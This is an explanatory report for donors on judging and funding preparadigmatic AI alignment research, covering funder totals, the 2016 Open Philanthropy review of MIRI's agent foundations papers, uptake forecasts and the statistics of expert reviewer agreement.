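# How philanthropists can evaluate and fund preparadigmatic AI safety research

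## What preparadigmatic AI safety research is and who pays for it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, accidents or people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Some of this work resembles ordinary engineering, with tests and scores, but some is preparadigmatic, meaning that researchers do not yet agree on the central problems, the methods or what would count as a solution. This is most true of alignment theory, the mathematical and conceptual work on how to make AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue intended goals. Foundations and private donors pay for much of this research, and they have to choose between projects without a settled science to guide them.

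### Kuhn's term and the quarrel over it

The word "preparadigmatic" goes back to Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that researchers in a mature science mostly solve puzzles. They share theories, instruments and values, and above all a few admired pieces of past work, such as Newton's *Principia* or Lavoisier's use of the chemical balance, which serve as models and are the paradigms. A paradigm gives researchers new puzzles, ways to attack them and a standard for judging solutions. Before a field has one, rival schools use different procedures and even different metaphysics, and spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals. The period ends when one school solves the problems they all share so impressively that members of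 the other schools join it.

The main problem for donors is that a preparadigmatic field has no agreed standard for judging results. If a donor asks an expert whether a finished result is good, the answer may depend on which school the expert belongs to, whereas a donor to a mature science can at least ask whether the result meets the field's own test.

Dovetail, a group that works on the mathematics of agents, calls AI alignment as a whole preparadigmatic in *Pre-paradigmatic* because researchers have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. It also holds that researchers broadly agree on the cluster of problems that needs a paradigm, but this may overstate the agreement. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals that are all called alignment: an AI that reliably does what its users ask, an AI whose use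 does not worsen harmful social trends, and an AI that does not pursue ends of its own against human interests. A project can serve one of these ideals and conflict with another. Training a model to state fewer falsehoods makes it more reliable and may reduce misinformation, but a researcher who fears a takeover by AI may object because it makes the system more competent without changing its aims. A donor who decides to fund alignment has not yet chosen which of these ideals to support.

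*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Lee Sharkey, 2025) disputes the label for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. Sharkey argues that its researchers took nearly all their concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience. In both fields, for instance, showing that a single neuron takes part in some interesting computation counts as a contribution. Sharkey grants that the conclusion changes if one sees mechanistic interpretability as a branch of machine learning instead. Kuhn's stages may also not suit a field that exists to make one particular technology safe, since they rest on historical case studies. The label is therefore a matter of degree, but a donor can still get some use out of it by asking whether researchers from rival camps would recognise a given result as progress.

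### What the theorists do

Agent foundations research looks for the right mathematical definitions of concepts like "agent", "goal" and "optimisation" for reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. Dovetail describes many of its problems as finding definitions, or as "deconfusion". A good year's work may produce a definition, and there is no benchmark for judging how good it is.

Singular learning theory is closer to existing AI systems. Many different settings of a neural network's adjustable parameters produce the same behaviour, and the theory relates the geometry of those settings to what the network learns and how it generalises. The nonprofit Timaeus has led work applying the theory to alignment. Several of its staff have joined researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute to found Resolution, a large new nonprofit for alignment theory. The founders say the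 theory might show when to intervene in training, but cannot show what behaviour to aim for.

That second question belongs to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work people cannot check directly. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth. Theorists in this area look for an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes acceptably low with enough training time and data. Such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution's founders do not expect to supply one for neural networks. They plan to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training, and then to bring actual training as close to those assumptions as they can. Even a correct theorem could be of no use, because debate may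 have a safe equilibrium that no practical training run reaches.

In empirical safety work such as model evaluation, researchers give an existing system tasks designed to reveal a fault, such as dishonesty, and count how often it appears. When a fault is that well defined, AI systems can now do part of the work of fixing it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten such failures and compares AI systems with 28 people experienced in technical safety work. According to the paper, its results hold for tasks measurable with public benchmarks or automated audits, and may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Most alignment theory is research of that kind.

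### Hard to verify, slow to pay

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) divides research tasks into crisp ones, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, and fuzzy ones, where they may not. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, but deciding whether it bears on a real AI system is a fuzzy one. A donor is paying for that judgment at least as much as for the proof. Nobody can safely test a very capable system where it could do grave harm, so researchers study proxies, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then argue about how to interpret the results.

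In other sciences, later experiments have corrected much bad judgment. Physicists believed for decades that a luminiferous aether carried light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in alignment, the correcting observation could be the deployment of a misaligned system. They also worry that people who treat ten studies with a shared assumption as ten independent pieces of evidence will end up far too confident. Among the tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, they list allocating resources between research directions, which is what grantmakers do.

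Donors also can't just apply the standards of mainstream AI research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes those standards as rewarding average performance, but alignment needs evidence about the worst case. A strong record of benchmark results is therefore weaker evidence of good alignment work than it seems.

This research is also slow to produce results. Resolution's founders write that none of the existing nonprofits in alignment theory has yet changed how deep learning works at the scale of the leading systems. They have an organisation to promote, but their judgment also covers Timaeus, so it deserves some weight. They also think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, so donors may be funding slow work that has little time to succeed.

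Even in hindsight, researchers can disagree about the value of early work, as they do about mechanistic interpretability, which goes back to around 2012. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), the researcher Dan Braun complained that job and funding incentives work against ambitious safety research. Buck Shlegeris of the safety laboratory Redwood Research replied that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety because of what the people in it could have done instead. Sharkey, however, counts many of its early papers as excellent.

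### The money

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from a career-advice charity, estimates that all donations to AI safety in 2017 totaled around $9 million. In 2025, a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave more than $400 million. 80,000 Hours received that figure privately, and Coefficient is its main funder, but the figure agrees with a count of public grant lists in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which found $409 million.

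Coefficient's published figures are lower because they cover less. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, lists $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and over $1 billion on track for 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The table shows the eight largest funders by expected 2026 giving, with Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026.

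| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 2025 counted from two public grant lists; 2026 is a plan |
| OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | $250M | Estimate; no list of AI resilience grants published |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | $60M | $200M | 2025 from a staff member's post; 2026 is a target from a hiring page since removed |
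| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | $100M | 2026 is a ceiling for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation (pools money from over a dozen donors) | no figure | $100M | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published totals; 2026 still open to revision |
| Lightcone Commons (shared grant rounds) | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Estimate for 2025; private communication for 2026 |

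Five smaller funders on Manifund's list add about $53 million for 2026. None of these totals separates alignment theory from the rest of AI safety, but Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, which shows that theory work can now get very large sums.

Across all thirteen rows of the list, Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the 2025 money and roughly 54% of what the funders expect to give in 2026. These shares are approximate because some dollars appear in two rows. The money is also less dispersed than the list makes it look. Coefficient mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also giving $29 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, alongside $34 million from the fund's founding donor, Jaan Tallinn, and both men are backing Lightcone Commons. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that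 both fortunes depend heavily on the value of AI companies. If that is right, one market crash could reduce the funding in several rows at once.

### Too few people to read the proposals

Staff time now limits grantmaking more than money does. Coefficient calls it the main constraint on its work, and 80,000 Hours heard the same from other large funders. Manifund counts 43 Coefficient grant staff on AI teams, or about $23 million in grants per person for 2026. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to distribute $40 million with about one full-time employee. More money may be coming, since Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

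Small grants take far more reading time per dollar than large ones. Manifund's new programme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications and made 33 grants from a total of $1 million. An average member of Coefficient's AI teams directs that much funding in a little over two weeks.

Coefficient has responded by making bigger grants and cutting steps from its approval process. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got approval for $10 million towards a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. This approach makes sense if you expect transformative AI soon, but it probably disadvantages unfamiliar theory from little-known people, which takes the longest to read.

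A donor who cannot do the reading can borrow someone else's judgment, or do with less of it:

- An expert panel scores proposals, and the funder pays for those at the top.
- In a funding lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough, and chance then chooses among some or all of them.
- A charity evaluator researches organisations and publishes recommendations, as GiveWell does in global health, where Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced the latest money to follow its advice.
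- A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity: the donor gives irrevocably, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later.
- In a donor lottery, donors pool their money and one of them, drawn with odds proportional to contribution, decides where all of it goes.
- In regranting, a funder gives budgets to individuals who make grants largely on their own judgment.
- In the S-Process, and on the related platform Lightcone Commons, several evaluators value the same projects and software helps to turn their views into allocations.

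### Counterfactual impact and hits-based giving

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it, including what other funders would have done. Hits-based giving means accepting that most grants will achieve little, because the donor expects a few very large successes to make the whole portfolio worthwhile.

Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to each of ten theory projects, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of producing a result the donor values at $3 million and otherwise produces nothing. Each grant is then worth $300,000 on average, three times its cost, even though nine in ten fail on average and there is a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that all ten do. If each project also had a 60% chance of getting the same money elsewhere, the grant would make a difference only in the other 40% of cases, and its average value would fall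 to $120,000. Once the chance of other funding passes two in three, the grant is worth less than it costs, unless the funder who would otherwise have paid spends the $100,000 on something else that is good.

80,000 Hours thinks donors overrate the chance that someone else will step in. Promising projects go unnoticed, and money can arrive too late to help. Coefficient's Catherine Brewer describes two researchers leaving a major AI laboratory who had other job offers and would probably not have started their organisation if the grant had come more slowly. But some projects lack money because other funders found a flaw. Because Coefficient is such a dominant funder, its reason for not funding a project matters a lot, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether Coefficient rejected a proposal after considering it or never had time to read it.

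The example is also too optimistic because it values failure at zero. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regret grants that did harm, including grants for low-quality research that discredited a promising approach.

The 1 in 10 chance is a guess. If the true chance were 1 in 50, each grant would be worth $60,000 before any allowance for other funders, and the donor would be wasting money. All ten projects would then fail 82% of the time, compared with 35% if the chance were 1 in 10. Ten failures in a row are therefore only weak evidence that the donor chose badly, and in alignment theory even that evidence could take years to collect.

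## What a funder can check before alignment theory has results

Alignment theory may take years to produce a result that changes how anyone builds AI. Before then, a donor can check whether the researchers have proved something or explained precisely why a problem is hard. The donor can also check whether they have a record of earlier work and an argument for how their current work would make AI safer. If they have finished papers, the donor can ask experts to read them and find out whether other people have begun to use them.

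The best public evidence about these signals comes from the 2016 review by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose main work was agent foundations. The funder published many of the individual reviews and MIRI published a reply, so outsiders can compare several signals on the same few papers.

### Proofs, obstacles, arguments and records

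A correct proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but in 2016 checking one required a specialist. MIRI's paper "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" is about a forecaster that predicts the outputs of computations while the answers arrive later and later. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an external reviewer found gaps in the lemma that supports the main theorem. At one point the proof treated a random quantity as fixed. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, agreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that the proof was a bit lax, and a colleague posted clarifications.

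So the check worked, but Open Philanthropy could not use it to judge whether the theorem mattered. The same reviewer called the results only vaguely relevant to good reasoning with limited computing power. The theorem assumes that one of the available forecasters already makes the best possible predictions, and one of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought it therefore did not address the fundamental difficulty.

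In an email that Soares appended to his comments, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the techniques that end up in a safe AI to have very simple cores, which most reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. On this view, a difficult proof is not a sign of valuable work. He may be right, but a donor who accepts this can no longer reject a theory because it fails to impress reviewers, and needs some other test.

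Yudkowsky's own test of progress was conceptual clarity, which he illustrated with an AI's off switch. People joke that holding the switch might be dangerous. The first real advance is to recognise the open problem of how to design an AI that is indifferent to whether someone switches it off. The next is to solve it for an idealised AI with unlimited computing power, and a solution that works with real machine learning comes much later. An early proposal by the researcher Stuart Armstrong failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as progress because anyone who knows it also knows what needs fixing.

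A donor can check fairly easily whether an obstacle is clearly stated by asking a mathematician from outside the project to restate the problem and say what would count as solving it. But the obstacle may exist only within the researchers' own framework. One adviser thought there were easier ways around a logical obstacle that MIRI was working on, such as an AI that improves only some of its parts at a time. Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and found that it did not help. A donor could usefully ask any theorist which easier solutions they have tried and why these failed.

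Funders also need to check the argument that the work would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy asked its advisers which obstacle to safe AI each paper addressed, whether the obstacle was real, and how the work was most likely to prove relevant or irrelevant. A donor can ask an applicant the same questions and read the answers in an afternoon. Understanding the research in depth takes much longer. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and Open Philanthropy still was not confident that it fully understood the research.

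This test favours people who write well, and it can be unfair to early work. Soares wrote that the choice of problem depends on mathematical intuitions that are very hard to pass on. But a written argument shows where people disagree. Soares traced most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisers' to two questions that checking MIRI's proofs would not have answered: how hard it is to make smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can change which kind of AI comes first.

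A researcher's record is the easiest evidence to obtain. In *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI scored its progress against its earlier predictions. It gave its work on robust delegation, which includes the problem of how an agent can trust its successors, a 4 for 2017 after predicting a 1. MIRI deserves credit for publishing the prediction, but it also assigned the score. If the score was fair, even the people doing the work did not foresee how much progress they would make that year.

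Funders also need to be careful when judging researchers by their records in other fields. Resolution cites the reputations of two of its founders: Geoffrey Irving, who helped establish today's main alignment technique at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured post in pure mathematics. Their records are good reasons to expect competent work, but weaker evidence that they have chosen the right problems.

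### Twelve reviewers and half a million dollars

For the 2016 review, MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy asked it to favour work by newer staff, because a grant would pay for more new staff. Four results were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to settle, such as the claim that a very distant digit of pi is a 7. The fifth, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", was about letting a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, reason about its own proofs. HOL is a logic used in such programs.

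Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student were external reviewers. Only Christiano and Dewey reviewed the fifth result, on "logical induction", which was still confidential. At the end, the staff and advisers met for a day to discuss what they had read.

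The two groups answered different questions. According to the email Soares reproduced, Open Philanthropy wanted the outsiders to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and how difficult the results were, and whether they improved understanding of reasoning under computational limits. It did not ask them about AI risk. The advisers judged how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, and then how much the risk from AI would fall if more work of this kind were done.

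The outsiders disagreed even about questions that seem factual. One thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results of the delays paper in a day or two. The other estimated that a postdoc or junior professor who already knew the area would need a couple of weeks, plus another month or two to write a correct proof. The first believed nobody else had studied unbounded delays, but the second listed nine related works and said at least two of them already allowed for such delays. The next section covers how often expert reviewers disagree in general.

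The HOL paper divided opinion in a different way. Its external reviewer, a logician, called it an important milestone and guessed that about 20 people in the world could start such a project straight away. One adviser thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research because they expected future AI systems to rely on heuristics rather than reason mainly by proving theorems. Another rated it about as promising as other safety proposals. If Open Philanthropy had consulted only the logician, it would have formed a much better opinion of MIRI.

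Open Philanthropy found the work technically nontrivial but, apart from the HOL paper, unimpressive. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. That judgment has held up so far. Ten years later, the leading systems are all products of deep learning, and by Resolution's account no theory nonprofit has yet changed how deep learning works at the scale of those systems.

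Soares had predicted much of this. Before the reviews, he gave the delays paper an 8% chance of a "good" verdict from external reviewers and gave "Inductive Coherence", another logical uncertainty paper, a 20% chance. He expected lukewarm reviews whether or not MIRI had made progress, because the reviewers did not share its reasons for caring about the problems. He was wrong in places. He gave the HOL paper only a 10% chance, and he said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the delays result incorrect.

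His argument has some force. For illustration, suppose a donor thinks a theory has a 30% chance of being valuable, and that a reviewer would be enthusiastic about 20% of valuable theories and 8% of the rest. A lukewarm review then lowers the donor's estimate only from 30% to 27%. Whenever good and bad theories both tend to get lukewarm reviews, one such review is weak evidence, though several together are stronger.

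Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 for one year. It decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. The grant was still the largest MIRI had received, according to MIRI (2016).

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for funding MIRI at all. It was unsure of its own assessment, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. It also valued MIRI's early work drawing attention to the alignment problem, hoped to bring more researchers and more varied ideas into the field, and wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for their time on the review. It thought one could make a case for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year. The reviews therefore helped Open Philanthropy rule out the largest grant, but did not determine the final figure. That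 seems a small result for the work of twelve reviewers and 100 hours of Dewey's time, unless one also counts the value of the published reviews to other donors.

### One enthusiastic reviewer

The confidential result became the paper "Logical Induction". It describes a way to assign and revise probabilities for mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against those probabilities while risking only a limited amount. The idea came from two of the papers that had not impressed the reviewers. "Inductive Coherence" gave a method that respects logical relations between statements, and the delays paper gave one that learns from statistical patterns. According to Soares, neither was very interesting by itself. MIRI was interested because the simple ways of doing each did not fit together, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction.

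In Open Philanthropy's published reviews, the adviser who read "Inductive Coherence" doubted that the paper would help much, but wrote that MIRI's difficulty in reconciling two notions of good reasoning was perhaps more interesting and might lead somewhere. That clear obstacle was a better guide to the next result than either theorem. A process that scores papers one at a time can easily miss this. Soares had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that he considered the two papers a single result.

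In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier rate, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason given in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* was a very positive review of logical induction by one machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so a large one no longer looked like such a strong endorsement. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the research.

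How much one enthusiastic review should count depends on what other reviewers thought. With the invented numbers above, a single enthusiastic review would raise a 30% estimate to 52%, but if the donor had also asked nine other independent reviewers and all were lukewarm, the estimate would fall to 23%. Open Philanthropy had better grounds for relying on one reviewer than this example suggests, because the enthusiast was judging a newer and stronger result and had rare qualifications. It also concluded only that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, which can be enough for hits-based giving. Still, a donor who hears of one distinguished supporter should ask how many other people read the work.

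In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years, with its view of the pros and cons largely unchanged, and in 2020 it recommended another $7.7 million. Its general support from 2016 to 2020 totaled about $14.6 million, though there is no published sign that the advisers had changed their minds.

MIRI was the first to lose hope in the work. From 2017 it put most of its effort into a new, engineering-heavy research programme separate from agent foundations, and in 2020 Soares said that programme had largely failed. In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its priority. At the end of June 2024 it parted with its agent foundations team. MIRI praised the team's work but said Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such research would yield significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. Abram Demski, a team member who co-wrote "Inductive Coherence",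 was still looking for funding in August (Demski 2024, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*).

Soares and Yudkowsky gave up because they thought too little time was left, and nobody had shown that the theory was wrong, so their decision does not prove the sceptical reviewers right. One MIRI employee, speaking personally in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational in discussions of agency. But the reviewers were right that the value of the work depended on when powerful AI would arrive and how it would be built. For a donor considering similar theory today, a view about timelines may be more useful than another opinion of the papers.

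### When proofs are cheap to check

The gaps in the delays paper are the kind of mistake a proof assistant catches. Someone has to translate the proof into a formal language first, which used to be slow, but AI systems now do much of this work and write research-level proofs themselves. Resolution cites the unit distance conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, which AI models helped disprove. The conjecture is about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A donor can now reasonably ask a theorist for a formal version of an important proof, or for an explanation of why there isn't one.

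One of Open Philanthropy's 2016 questions is therefore much less useful now. Open Philanthropy asked how many weeks or months another researcher would need to get the same result, partly to judge the ability of MIRI's staff. When a model can produce the proof, the answer is little help in judging the person who submitted it. Correct theorems will also become more common, so each one will be weaker evidence of a promising project.

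A proof assistant can check that a formal statement has been proved, but not whether its definitions are good, its assumptions hold in a real training run, or the abstract summarizes it fairly. The reviewer who found the gaps in the delays paper also doubted that its main theorem supported MIRI's description of it. Spotting that kind of problem still requires someone who understands both the mathematics and the AI systems, and such people are no easier to find than they were in 2016.

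This matters for the claim in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that theoretical research has "more sources of ground truth than empirical metric climbing". Metric climbing means changing a system until it scores better on some test. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* argues for metrics. Researchers who study reinforcement learning algorithms, for example, try to raise the average reward that a model earns in standard environments. The number is imperfect, but they agree that raising it is probably progress, and this agreement, which alignment research lacks, organises the whole field.

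Resolution's claim is strongest where AI systems do a lot of the research, because these systems can produce thousands of plausible results, and a failed proof can rule out a bad result that scores well on tests. Resolution wants to use proofs and experiments together because they catch false progress in different ways.

But a proof only shows that a theorem is true, and a donor wants to know whether an AI system is safe. In a review of "Inductive Coherence", one adviser explained that a system could satisfy the paper's definition of good reasoning and still, with limited computing time, be certain of things it had not proved, which might be dangerous. The adviser also explained that a system could violate the definition and be perfectly safe, as long as it knew how uncertain it was. A benchmark may be a poor proxy for safety, but at least it measures a real system. Resolution concedes much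 of this. It calls its future proofs "toy", says an experiment could always add confidence to them, and suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

The claim is right about catching errors, but it hasn't been shown to hold for choosing directions. A donor can test a project by asking the applicant to list the theorem's assumptions, say which of them fail in real training, and describe an experiment that would come out differently if the theory were wrong. If the applicant can't describe such an experiment, the donor should know that funding the project means trusting the applicant's research taste, which may still be reasonable.

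Coefficient does not seem to have waited for answers of this kind. It confirmed the $160 million six weeks after the first conversation, and the sum is 320 times what MIRI received in 2016 after a long review. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs, which are much easier to check than whether the theory is good.

### Forecasting whether anyone will use it

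Uptake, meaning use of the work by people outside the project, is closer to what a donor wants than a correct proof is. It usually comes after the grant, but a funder can try to forecast it. In August 2026 FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool, published forecasts for 18 open AI safety proposals. For each, it asked whether a named outside actor would, by the end of 2028, take a publicly documented action that required substantial resources and relied on the project's new work. Passing citations and social media attention did not count.

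The tool estimated the probability if the donor gave nothing, a partial amount or the full request. The forecast at zero allows for other donors stepping in, so the difference between the forecasts at zero and full funding estimates the donor's counterfactual impact on uptake. The table shows the three rows closest to theory and the campaign group ControlAI, which had the largest gain. The last column divides each full request by the gain in that row.

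| Proposal | Outcome by end of 2028 | Partial and full amounts | Chance at zero, partial and full funding | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abram Demski, Understanding Trust | Two safety organisations or researchers adopt his work on tiling agents | $50,000; $144,000 | 22%, 28%, 33% | about $13,000 |
| Thane Ruthenis, standalone world-models | A recognised safety organisation or researcher adopts published results | $50,000; $200,000 | 21%, 29%, 34% | about $15,000 |
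| Timaeus | Two unaffiliated safety organisations or researchers use or extend its methods | $150,000; $589,000 | 46%, 47%, 49% | about $196,000 |
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US back its campaign statements | $250,000; $1 million | 39%, 54%, 70% | about $32,000 |

Demski's proposal continues work that MIRI dropped on tiling agents, which can trust successors built on the same principles. FutureSearch ranked the 18 proposals by total gain, which puts Demski's and Ruthenis's in the lower half. Per dollar, they rank second and third, behind AI Safety Camp, a research programme that asked for $50,000. For both proposals, the first $50,000 also produces more gain per dollar than the rest, so a small donor doesn't have to fund the whole request.

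Of the three theory projects, Timaeus has the best chance of having its methods adopted, but the donation would improve that chance the least. According to the forecast, whether others use its methods probably doesn't depend on this donor. Choosing by probability of success alone would therefore send the money to the project where it makes the least difference. This comparison doesn't apply to earlier grants, such as the seed money Timaeus received from a regrantor.

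Funders have reason to give these figures little weight. The employee who presented the results disclosed that FutureSearch has an interest in making its tool look useful. The tool ran an average of 78 searches per proposal but contacted none of the applicants. FutureSearch warns that the method gives too little attention to red flags that barely affect the chance of uptake. Small differences between rows mean little because the outcomes differ in difficulty, with Demski needing two adopters and Ruthenis only one. Nobody can score the forecasts until the end of 2028.

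A more serious problem is that uptake can be a poor measure of value. In a small field, the people who adopt a method often share its inventor's assumptions and sometimes the same funder, so their adoption is not independent evidence. A 2028 deadline also counts against work that needs ten years. If the MIRI employee is right, ideas from agent foundations spread widely, but MIRI's leaders still came to think that those ideas would not help in time. Laboratories may also adopt a method because it makes their systems more capable, which could leave the world less safe.

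Even so, the exercise is worth copying without the software. Before making a grant, a donor can write down who should be using the work by a certain date, and for what, then ask the applicant whether that is a fair test. This takes an hour and makes it harder for either of them to redefine success later.

### What counts as progress

None of these checks helps much when grantmakers disagree about what they are looking for. In *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, a grantmaker whom a private donor has brought into Lightcone Commons says they want to fund technical work ambitious enough to apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. The examples include Demski's research, the agenda of the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy (whose draft was one of the five results in the 2016 review) and some of the work at Resolution.

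The same grantmaker is mostly not excited by model evaluations, and names METR, one of the best-known groups in that area. The grantmaker argues that evaluations can give warnings but cannot solve the problem, and may help developers build more capable systems. The grantmaker also calls interpretability "mostly harmful to fund", expecting it to reveal enough about neural networks to make them more powerful before it can make them safe. Theory that only explains how machine learning works is excluded too, unless it has a clear path to aligning superintelligence. Timaeus's singular learning theory might or might not meet that condition.

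In 2016 Open Philanthropy suspected that safety research works best when closely tied to the latest machine learning, and it considered MIRI's distance from that work a weakness. Someone who wants alignment to become a science that advances by improving measurable scores would presumably see a better auditing score as progress, while the Lightcone grantmaker might see it as a distraction.

The choice of what to fund depends largely on whether methods that work on today's systems will still work on systems far more capable than people. If they will, evaluations and interpretability are already producing useful results, and agent foundations looks like a slow, indirect approach. Otherwise, much of the field's measurable progress is irrelevant, and the theory that impressed few reviewers in 2016 is closer to what is needed. Nobody can test this yet, so a donor who lets an expert decide is also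 choosing that expert's answer to the question.

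## How far expert reviewers agree

To avoid depending on any one expert's view, public research funders ask several experts to score each proposal and then combine the scores. This works well only if the experts largely agree on what makes a proposal good. Researchers have measured that agreement for decades, but almost entirely in established sciences, where reviewers at least share methods, so their results may overstate how much reviewers of alignment theory would agree.

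### From scores to a funding line

Researchers have studied the review procedure of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest funder of biomedical research, more closely than any other funder's. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure. Before the panel meets, three of its members read a proposal closely, write critiques, and score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor) on significance, investigator, innovation, approach and research environment, and overall. An official averages the three overall scores, and the panel discusses only the half of the proposals with the better averages.

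At the meeting, the three reviewers state their scores and summarise their critiques, and the whole panel discusses the proposal. The three then announce their final scores, which may have changed. The other members score the proposal privately, and NIH expects them to stay within the three reviewers' range or tell the panel if they go outside it. The final score is the average of everyone's scores, multiplied by ten. NIH uses these scores to set a funding cutoff and usually doesn't fund proposals that miss it.

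Most panel members vote on proposals that only three members have reviewed in depth. The panel doesn't discuss proposals with poor early scores, so those three reviewers can eliminate a proposal before the meeting starts.

### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of inter-rater reliability, meaning how far independent reviewers of the same proposal agree, is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals and not between reviewers:

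ICC = variance between proposals ÷ (variance between proposals + variance among reviewers of the same proposal)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 if reviewers of the same proposal always give the same score, and 0 if their scores are no more alike than scores for two different proposals.

Funders usually average several scores, which cancels out some of the reviewers' individual errors. If one reviewer's score has a reliability of ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviewers:

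kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.25, a typical value for grant review, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.75 / 1.5, or 0.5. Reaching 0.8 takes twelve reviewers (3 / 3.75), four times as much work.

*Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures* (Bartoš and Martinková, 2022) shows how to calculate how many bad decisions a funder will make from a reliability such as 0.5. The method assumes that every proposal has a true merit, that reviewers make random errors in estimating it, and that merit and errors both follow bell curves. The error rate then depends only on the reliability and the share of proposals that the funder accepts. The table applies the method to a funder that accepts the top fifth, with ρ at 0.25.

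| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability of the average | Funded proposals that are not truly in the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 43% |
| 12 | 0.80 | 26% |

Choosing at random would be wrong 80% of the time, so three reviewers are much better than none. Many of their mistakes would also be small, such as choosing a proposal just below the true top fifth over one just inside it. But these error rates are minimums, because the method assumes that reviewers measure the right thing on average.

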